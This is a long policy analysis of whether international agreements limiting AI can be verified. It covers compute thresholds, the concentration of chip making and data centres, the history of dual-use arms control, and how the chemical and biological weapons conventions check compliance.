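# Can AI verification work without concentrated computing power?

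## Verification, computing power and widely made hardware

Verification means checking whether a party does what it has agreed or claims to do. States use it to police arms treaties, and researchers are now working out how states might use it for artificial intelligence (AI). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists three purposes for it: to detect breaches of an agreement, to deter them, and to let parties that comply prove it.

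Most plans for limiting advanced AI start from hardware. The most capable models need very large numbers of specialised chips, a handful of companies make those chips, and the chips sit in very large buildings, so an inspector has few places to look. This reasoning holds for specialised chips, but it is much less clear how much of it applies to gaming computers or drones, which many companies make and far more people own.

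### What a verifier has to do

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size. A verifier has to find every machine that could do the forbidden training, including machines that the other side has not declared. It also has to tell permitted use of those machines from forbidden use, and learn of a breach early enough for someone to respond.

A satellite photograph may show a verifier where a data centre is, a building full of networked computers, without showing what the computers are doing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and that even the operator would have to monitor its computers to tell AI work from other work.

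Detecting a violation in time is harder for AI than for most weapons, because the forbidden product is a file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies across many chips. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but nobody has a reliable way to show a rival state that every copy of a model has been deleted. An inspector who learns of a training run the week after it ends can therefore do little about the breach.

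*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight published proposals by the problem each one addresses: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, or finding chips that are already hidden. The last two problems both involve locating chips, and the proposals give them less attention than monitoring chips whose location is known. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first as violations require less hardware. They do not discuss what anyone would do after detection.

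### Compute and how to count it

"Compute" is the field's word for the computing power used to train or run AI models. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step by a computer. The size of a job is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, unlike the graphics cards in gaming computers and the general processors in every computer. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which has a specified speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second in low-precision arithmetic, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI converts collections of different chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their rated speeds.

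A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 chip running constantly at its rated speed would need about 160 years to perform that many operations, while ten thousand would need about six days. Real training runs are slower, but such a threshold is enforceable only because of the large gap between what one chip and a hall full of chips can do. For now, developers report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical means of checking those reports.

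During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using a vast body of data. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inference worldwide still uses an enormous amount of compute because companies serve so many users at once, but one determined user needs little. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, making it "open-weight", anyone with suitable hardware can run it, so a rule about use applies to many more people than a rule about training.

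### Why compute looked governable

Sastry and colleagues set out the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. They argued that computing power has four useful properties that the other inputs to AI mostly lack.

Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and industrial cooling. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Information can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and read their specifications, whereas there is no comparable measure of a research team's skill. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in a few firms that newcomers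 would struggle to match. The table lists the ratings that Sastry and colleagues assigned.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

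The "high" ratings in the compute column apply to AI chips in bulk. A single H100 under a desk is no easier to detect than any other computer, and a verifier would have to find it before they could stop its owner from using it. Only its speed is as easy to state as it is for chips in bulk. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy. They also describe concentration as a key factor behind the other three properties. If that is right, a loss of concentration would weaken those properties too.

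### Three concentrations

In this debate, "concentration" refers to three things that can change independently: who makes the chips, who houses them and who develops the leading models.

Chip making is the most concentrated stage. An AI chip combines a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and a dense package that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. TSMC also packages the leading AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* gives their estimated revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron, which add up to 101% because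 of rounding.

The concentration of memory production is most likely to weaken in China. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, has begun to produce an advanced grade of high-bandwidth memory in small quantities. In late October, Popa (2026), citing Reuters in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, wrote that the company planned to start production proper within two months, even though only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. A month later, no Chinese maker was producing in volume, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, but the Chinese technology company Huawei was shipping its own high-bandwidth memory without naming the source. Poor yields make memory expensive, but a state that wants chips badly enough can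 pay. A supplier that nobody can name is the more serious problem for a verifier who hopes to count AI chips by counting their parts.

Large data centres can be less concentrated than the chip industry, because a company can put the chips it buys anywhere. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The amount outside the five companies also grew, because the total grew so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, after a year in which the stock tripled. The compute outside the five companies therefore rose from less than 2.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2024 to nearly 6 million at the end of 2025. A verifier worried about a secret training run of 100,000 chips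 should look at these amounts rather than the percentages.

Chips owned outside the big five are not necessarily hidden. Their owners include Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms and some AI developers. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's AI compute to unnamed "Other" customers, and its count for China leaves out smuggled chips. Ownership figures also do not show how many buildings hold the chips, which matters because satellite images reliably reveal only sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts.

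The third group is the leading developers, who often rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each used at the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide; Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five probably used less than half of the AI compute then in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The developer using a data centre can change while the owner stays the same, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, which was built by SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI and has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

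The number of AI developers could grow without any new data centres, because new developers could rent computing power. At present, however, the leading developers seem to be extending their lead. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Computing power could spread out across smaller data centres if chip sellers turned to small buyers or if developers learned to train one model across many small sites. This could happen even if TSMC and ASML kept their positions in the chip supply chain. Chip making could also spread to Chinese factories while the finished chips still went to a few very large data centres.

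Each change would weaken a different kind of check. Counting chips as they leave the factory depends on having few factories, inspecting sites depends on having few large sites, and questioning or auditing developers depends on having few developers worth auditing. Barnett judges new chip production considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

Opinions differ on how long the supply chain will stay narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. Ansari thinks the opportunity to use its concentration is shrinking, and cites an estimate that monitoring devices inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. By that estimate, the supply chain would have to stay concentrated for five and a half to eight years for such devices to be of much use. Chinese memory production is advancing faster than that,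 although a rival supply chain would also need other parts.

### Ordinary computers and machines that carry AI

The widely made hardware that escapes this scheme is of two kinds, and they escape it for different reasons.

Ordinary computers include desktops with consumer graphics cards, laptops, phones and small office servers. Many of their processors come from the same few factories as AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took only about 12% of the world's most advanced processor output in 2025, and much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. A monitor at the factories could count all these processors but would then have to track each device to its owner. Concentrated manufacturing therefore helps a verifier only when a small number of owners also hold the finished products.

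Research on verification has mostly set ordinary computers aside. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and general processors from their analysis and leave to others the question of whether such chips can be used for violations. Sastry and colleagues describe American export rules that made exceptions for consumer-grade chips, and warn that the growing power of those chips could defeat the rules' purpose. These limits are sensible for a paper or a regulation, but they do not establish that ordinary computers are harmless.

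Verification on ordinary computers depends on which forbidden kinds of training or inference can run on unregistered hardware, and whether a verifier could detect them without monitoring the hardware itself.

Rules on AI carried on board physical machines, such as drones, are also hard to verify. Drones are visible objects that companies in many countries build, but a rule is likely to forbid a behaviour. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input, and a drone that does this can look exactly like one that a pilot steers by radio. Sastry and colleagues ask in a footnote how anyone can verify autonomy if the system looks and behaves the same from the outside. Compute thresholds do not help, because specialised systems can perform well in a narrow task with far less compute than a leading general model. Sastry and colleagues name specialised military AI as a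 case that probably needs other methods.

Verifiers may also detect a breach later with drones than with training runs. They hope to intervene in a training run before the model exists, but the first sign of a breach involving a drone may be the attack itself. That leaves post-hoc verification, which means establishing after a weapon was used whether its use broke a rule. Verification therefore depends on whether an inspector can tell, from the machine beforehand or from the wreckage and records afterwards, that it chooses its targets without a person.

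## How dual-use technology shaped past arms control

An inspector who cannot tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one faces an old problem in arms control. Nearly every weapon that states have tried to limit is closely related to a civilian technology, and someone has to tell the two apart. Two political science studies use the history of arms negotiations to explain why states could do this for some dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) but not for others. One ends by predicting that controls on military AI will fail.

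### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base and what else it holds. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why agreements are rare even though they would save both sides the money spent on an arms race. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but this does not account for states refusing inspections that could show they are not cheating.

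The study turns this into a model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement deters cheating if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

The more a weapon would change the balance of power, the more closely the other side has to watch for secret arming. Take an invented example in which each round of secret arming costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success. Avoiding an arms race saves the two sides 20, which the watching state can pass on as a reward for compliance. If the cheat would be 40 better off with the new weapon than under punishment, monitoring has to catch at least 19% of the rounds that have not succeeded. If the cheat would be 80 better off, monitoring has to catch at least 69% of them.

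An arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to detect violations, but with too much disclosure, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if adequate monitoring reveals less than that. A state that can monitor well enough with its own satellites and spies does not need inspectors. Between the world wars, states could monitor battleships without inspectors because the ships took years to build in open shipyards. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which did need inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because it did not want France to discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen.

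A state that turns inspectors away may be cheating, or it may be protecting something else. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials misread this as a sign of guilt. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was in charge of his personal security too, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

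Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy by limiting what inspectors see. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of land-based missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they could not accept their own proposal and settled for narrower access. This included a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could likewise make AI rules credible without exposing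 secrets.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the cost of monitoring is negligible compared with the cost of arming. This is reasonable for a missile factory. But if a rule covered ordinary computers, which have millions of owners, the cost of monitoring could be the main obstacle, and the model has no term for it. Coe and Vaynman do point out that a capability needs more intrusive inspection if it is small, quick to make and spread over many sites.

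### Two properties of a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make these problems worse. It distinguishes a detection problem, in which inspectors see too little to catch violations, from a disclosure problem, in which inspections reveal too much, and traces each to a property of the technology.

The first property is distinguishability: how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. A researcher scores it by considering four things:

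- whether the military and civilian versions look different;
- whether they require different development and production methods;
- whether armed forces deploy the technology in a recognisable way;
- how quickly someone could convert the civilian version into a weapon.

The second property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technology spreads. If a technology is everywhere, an inspector checking one use will see many others. Military and civilian integration get separate scores. Submarines, for example, score high for military integration and low for civilian.

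Every score is either high or low. Vaynman and Volpe applied the scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons since about 1760. Five of these changed score over time, which gives 29 episodes. The table shows what the theory predicts for each combination of scores and what happened.

| Technology | Episodes | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Few obstacles to agreement | Agreements on both: long-range rockets from 1970 and space technology before 1970 |
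| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Narrow agreements, probably with intrusive inspections | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early rifles or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Agreements that keep inspectors out or restrict them | Limits in most cases, checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections; airships, railcars and torpedoes told the researchers little |
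| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | No workable agreement | No new agreements on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones after 2006 or space technology after 1970; one on biological weapons, with serious verification problems |

The researchers call the last group the "dead zone". Inspectors would need close access to tell permitted from forbidden use, but granting that access is too risky for states. In the other groups, a state faces at most one of these two problems and can often work around it.

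### Missiles, satellites and nuclear plants

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, shorter-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. At that time a space rocket and a long-range missile were often the same machine. Sputnik, the first satellite, was launched in 1957 on a modified missile. In 1962 US intelligence analysts reported that they had identified the main Soviet space facilities, but that the space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. The American plan therefore required both countries to declare their rocket factories, announce every launch and let inspectors examine each rocket beforehand, but the Soviet Union refused.

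By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had become less alike. The superpowers put missiles in hardened silos, and later on mobile launchers, so that the missiles could survive an attack and be fired at short notice. Space rockets became larger, continued to use liquid fuel and stood for days on open launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two superpowers limited long-range missiles through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), relying on their own satellites to check compliance.

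Jane Vaynman co-wrote two studies of the same pair of negotiations. With Volpe, she credits the change in the rockets, and with Coe, she credits better satellites. The 1962 report supports the rocket explanation, because analysts could already see the launch sites and still could not tell the programmes apart. But a silo helps a verifier only if the verifier can photograph it. Both changes were probably necessary, and one pair of negotiations can't show which mattered more. American officials also privately worried that inspections for the freeze would reveal details of their own warheads, a disclosure problem that the theory gives no reason to expect with such an isolated technology.

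The superpowers did not redesign their missiles to make verification easier, and the difference between missiles and space rockets could disappear again. Iran, for example, has launched satellites from a mobile launcher and tested solid-fuel rockets for space use.

By contrast, early satellites had few uses, and their orbits often revealed which one, since spy satellites usually passed over the poles. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was therefore an easy test of arms control. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit but provides for no inspections, because US officials trusted their own tracking and thought neither side had much reason to cheat, as missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply.

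Spacecraft became much better at manoeuvring and docking during the 1970s, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove was harmless. Armed forces had also come to depend on satellites for navigation, targeting and intelligence, and businesses were using them too. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk" to sensitive information about US space systems and could also harm civilian uses of space.

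In June 1979, the two superpowers signed a second SALT agreement on missiles while making little progress on anti-satellite weapons. This contrast is perhaps the best evidence in the dataset that technology has an effect of its own, and that poor relations alone don't explain these failures.

Nuclear technology has few uses, but it is hard to tell whether those uses are civilian or military. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the plant that enriches it can continue until the uranium is fit for a bomb. A senior US official said in 1967 that states could often locate nuclear facilities on their own but could rarely tell what went on inside without inspection. A verifier viewing a data centre by satellite has much the same difficulty telling what the computers inside are doing.

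The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left enrichment legal, but it required states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to open their civilian plants to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). American officials had worked out in 1965 that checking an enrichment plant would require constant access to the perimeter of its buildings, measurement of the electricity going in, and an account of the uranium entering and leaving.

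States accepted inspections of their nuclear plants because these revealed little about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they didn't mention risks to the rest of the country's defences. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. The system was less effective against undeclared plants. After investigators exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the early 1990s, the IAEA pressed states to accept more intrusive inspections.

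Concentration, as well as isolation, may help explain why nuclear inspections worked. Coe and Vaynman observe that plants making bomb material are typically large, few and slow to produce it. Vaynman and Volpe do not score how many factories or owners a technology has. Because nuclear technology was both isolated and concentrated, its record cannot show whether inspections would have worked without concentration.

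Germany after the First World War comes closer to testing whether inspectors can monitor a dispersed industry. The victors had banned it from making most weapons, but many of its 7,000 factories could produce both civilian and military goods. One firm made artillery under cover of railway work. Vaynman and Volpe stress that inspectors struggled to tell civilian from military production, even with repeated surprise visits, whereas Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the supervision had worked. If those officials were right, inspectors can cope with thousands of dispersed sites. But Germany had lost a war and could not refuse inspections, and no state negotiating as an equal has accepted similar inspections of its whole industry.

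### How drones changed groups

Drones were at first among the technologies that states could limit. From 1982 to 2006 they were easy to recognise as military because hardly any civilian ones existed. The Predator, an American drone that could carry missiles, needed bases and data links far beyond a hobbyist's means. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Companies then developed cheap drones for farming, construction and deliveries, and armed forces used the same advances. With a few modifications, the same drone could help in disaster relief or drop munitions. By 2019 the regulator had issued more than 1.1 million commercial licences.

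Drones therefore went from high distinguishability and low civilian integration to the reverse, while their military integration stayed high throughout. The existing rules became less effective as the technology spread. In 1987 a group of supplier states had agreed to limit exports of drones with a range above 300 kilometres and a payload above 500 kilograms. By 2012 those limits applied to only 7% of drone systems, and proposals to control other kinds of drone made no progress.

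Control over drones declined less than it might seem. The 1987 Missile Technology Control Regime restricted what its members sold, and they had only their own intelligence to check one another's compliance. Vaynman and Volpe count it as strong support for their theory, but the outcomes they list for those years include no limit on the drones a state could keep for itself. Export rules became harder to maintain, but the record doesn't show that states were ever able to verify one another's drone forces.

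The scores measure how easily an observer can tell a military drone from a civilian one, but a rule on autonomous weapons requires a different distinction. Even if a state admits a drone is military, an inspector still has to establish whether it chooses its own targets.

### What 29 episodes can show

Vaynman and Volpe defined the technologies, scored them and judged whether the outcomes fitted their theory. Under their codebook, the scorer weighs the attributes case by case, with no fixed formula, and already knows how the negotiations ended. This matters for chemical and biological weapons, both of which they describe as having narrow military roles and related civilian technologies in use throughout the economy. Yet they place chemicals among the technologies with few uses, and biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. Chemical weapons have an inspection treaty and biological weapons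 do not, so the placement fits the outcomes better than it fits the description.

The prediction for technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses is also difficult to prove wrong, because modest prospects for arms control are compatible with both failure and success. The study's appendix records both the failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear treaty as "strong" support.

The sample is also too small for a statistical test to mean much. Two of the four groups contain only two and five episodes, and space technology appears in both. The declassified documents are better evidence than the tally because they show officials giving verification as a reason for rejecting a deal while the talks were going on. This supports the claim that the two problems are real, but gives little idea of how often they decide the outcome.

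Politics can also outweigh technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* notes that Russia has suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and opposes intrusive inspections. This happened even though missiles had not become harder to recognise. Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, uses changes in domestic politics to explain when rivals reach agreements. This evidence does not contradict the 2023 theory, which is only that technology matters when other things are equal, but it makes forecasts based on technology alone risky.

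### Does the theory rule out controls on AI?

*Dual Use Deception* concludes that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". It argues that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose buried in the code. Inspectors would need to examine the software, but states would refuse because the same software will run throughout their armed forces and industries. These two problems would put AI in the dead zone.

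This is an extrapolation, because the dataset includes neither AI nor chips. Vaynman and Volpe included only complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out components such as microprocessors. In a quick coding in their appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, like the technologies in the dead zone. But they warn against counting such cases as evidence, since states had little to gain from limiting these technologies and never seriously tried. The lack of past chip treaties is therefore almost no evidence of whether states could verify one.

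The forecast also assumes a rule that forbids military use and permits civilian use. A cap on the size of training runs could instead apply to everyone, so an inspector would have to establish how much computing a run used, but not whether an army or a company had ordered it. The Treaty of Versailles is a partial precedent, since it prohibited Germany from building any submarine, even a commercial one. Germany evaded the ban, partly by working with foreign navies, but not by passing off warships as merchant vessels. Such a rule requires states to give up civilian benefits along with military ones, and for large AI models those benefits could be enormous.

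Widening the rule does not reduce the disclosure problem. A large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies at once, so measuring its work could expose information about all of them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) therefore places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. States may also tolerate less intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) predicts this will be the case while AI security remains a relatively low priority.

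The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States and China both make a category error when they treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a fair objection to counting "AI systems", which have no natural unit, but it is less convincing against counting the inputs, since Sastry and colleagues rated computing power as the easiest of them to measure.

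The pessimistic forecast therefore applies most strongly to rules on how armed forces use AI software, and much less to limits on very large training runs. Ordinary computers are closer to the military software case. People use them for many purposes, and an inspector couldn't tell a forbidden job from a permitted one from the outside and would have to look inside private homes and offices.

For technologies in the dead zone, *Dual Use Deception* suggests that states regulate conduct instead of possession. Observers can often see the effects of an action even when they cannot inspect the technology behind it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach by prohibiting the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. However, the paper acknowledges that this approach lets states respond only after the damage is done.

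Conduct rules would suit some kinds of AI better than others. A secret training run may have no visible effect until someone uses the model. A drone strike is visible, but investigators might not be able to tell from the crater whether the drone or a pilot chose the target. They could more easily check compliance with a rule that forbids a result, such as an attack on a hospital, regardless of how the target was chosen.

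## How treaties check chemicals, biology, conventional arms and landmines

The chemical industry is a better test of whether inspectors can check goods that many firms make than the nuclear industry is. Thousands of factories in some 90 countries make or use substances that could go into a weapon, and international inspectors have been visiting them since 1997. Treaties on biological weapons, tanks and aircraft, and landmines also cover things that many firms or laboratories can produce, but their negotiators chose very different ways of checking compliance.

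### Chemicals: lists, tonnages and visits

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

Industry needs many chemicals that can also kill. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines chemical weapons by their purpose, covering any toxic chemical that someone uses, or intends to use, to kill or harm people through its toxicity. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) applies this definition to epibatidine, a frog toxin that five European governments say they identified in samples from the body of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

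Inspectors can't measure what a chemical is intended for, so the convention also uses lists of chemicals and amounts. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes three lists, called schedules, that rank chemicals by their value for weapons and their peaceful uses. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, since some of these plants could switch to weapons work. The table shows the yearly amount at which a government must declare a plant.

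| Category | Chemicals | Declaration threshold per year | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | 100 grams for a research laboratory | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Some legitimate uses, such as an ink ingredient that also makes mustard gas | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale commercial uses, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 10 |
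| Other plants | Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes collecting them from industry, universities and public bodies. Governments have 90 days after the end of each year to report that year's activities, and they also forecast the coming year's work with scheduled chemicals. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states with activities to declare for 2024, 21 of which missed the deadline. Kuwait's figures arrived almost a year late. Lateness rarely indicates a weapons programme, but the OPCW uses these declarations to choose which plants to inspect, so it will never choose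 a plant that nobody declares.

Inspectors then visit a sample of the declared plants, most of which get five days' notice. The team tours the site, compares its records with the declaration and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If inspectors take samples, they can set their instrument to report only matches with a database of relevant chemicals, so that they don't learn a company's recipes. The factory sensor in the 1987 missile treaty similarly limited what inspectors could learn about permitted missiles.

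The OPCW carried out 200 of these industry inspections in 2025, across 39 states. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, although its director-general warned in March that rising travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. Around 5,000 plants were open to inspection in the 2010s, according to the OPCW's annual reports. If the number is still similar, the average plant can expect an inspection once every 25 years at the 2025 rate.

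Inspection rates vary widely around this average. The fewer than 30 Schedule 1 facilities receive 11 inspections a year, so each is visited every two or three years. Each of the more than 4,000 plants in the "other" category has about a 3% chance of a visit in any year, or roughly one in four over a decade. The convention also caps inspections of Schedule 3 and "other" plants at a combined 20 a year in any one country. In a country with 1,000 such plants, inspectors could therefore visit no more than 2% of them a year, so the countries with the largest chemical industries have the smallest share of these plants inspected.

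These odds would not deter a government that was confident of hiding its work from a one-day visit. For serious suspicions, the convention provides challenge inspections, its main tool against undeclared sites. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The other state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. According to the OPCW, no member has ever asked for one. Part of the reason is probably that an accuser might have to reveal what its spies know, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

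### Syria and the limits of a declaration

By July 2023, every state that had declared a chemical arsenal had destroyed it, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tons. Few arms treaties can match this, but the inspectors were checking weapons that governments had told them about.

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, as Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* recounts. Its government declared 26 locations, according to JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). An international mission removed more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed.

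The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. From 2014 its inspectors compiled a list of gaps and contradictions that eventually reached 26 issues, many of them involving large quantities of chemical agents or munitions. Only seven had answers by March 2026. Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights, the first time they had done this to any member, as Newsday notes. Inspectors had known for years that something was wrong but still couldn't get to the weapons.

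Inspectors made progress in Syria after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government invited in the OPCW, which now suspects that more than 100 further locations were involved in the programme. By March 2026 its teams had visited 20 of them and collected thousands of documents, and in May they reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. The Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November (Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Libya's hidden weapons also came to light after a revolution, when the new government in 2011 declared chemical shells that Muammar Gaddafi had concealed.

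Even a cooperative government can lose evidence whose location inspectors already know. In August 2025, experts from the old Syrian programme told the OPCW that 75 heavy, undeclared metal cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo. The area was too dangerous to visit, so the OPCW advised Syrian officials to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had taken them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from gas cylinders.

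The OPCW has done better at establishing that someone used a chemical weapon. In January 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. The finding came more than nine years after the attack, and the final investigation relied on access and documents from Syria's new government. It helps that poisons and their breakdown products can stay in the ground. Samples from one Syrian site in November 2025 still contained indicators of nerve agents, almost a year after Assad fell.

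The OPCW's mandate limits what it can do with such evidence elsewhere. Samples from Ukrainian battlefields contained CS, a riot-control gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare, but the organisation has no standing authority to identify who used it there. It also can't open an investigation in Sudan on its own initiative.

### Biology: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not create an inspectorate. Members exchange yearly reports about their laboratories and can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989.

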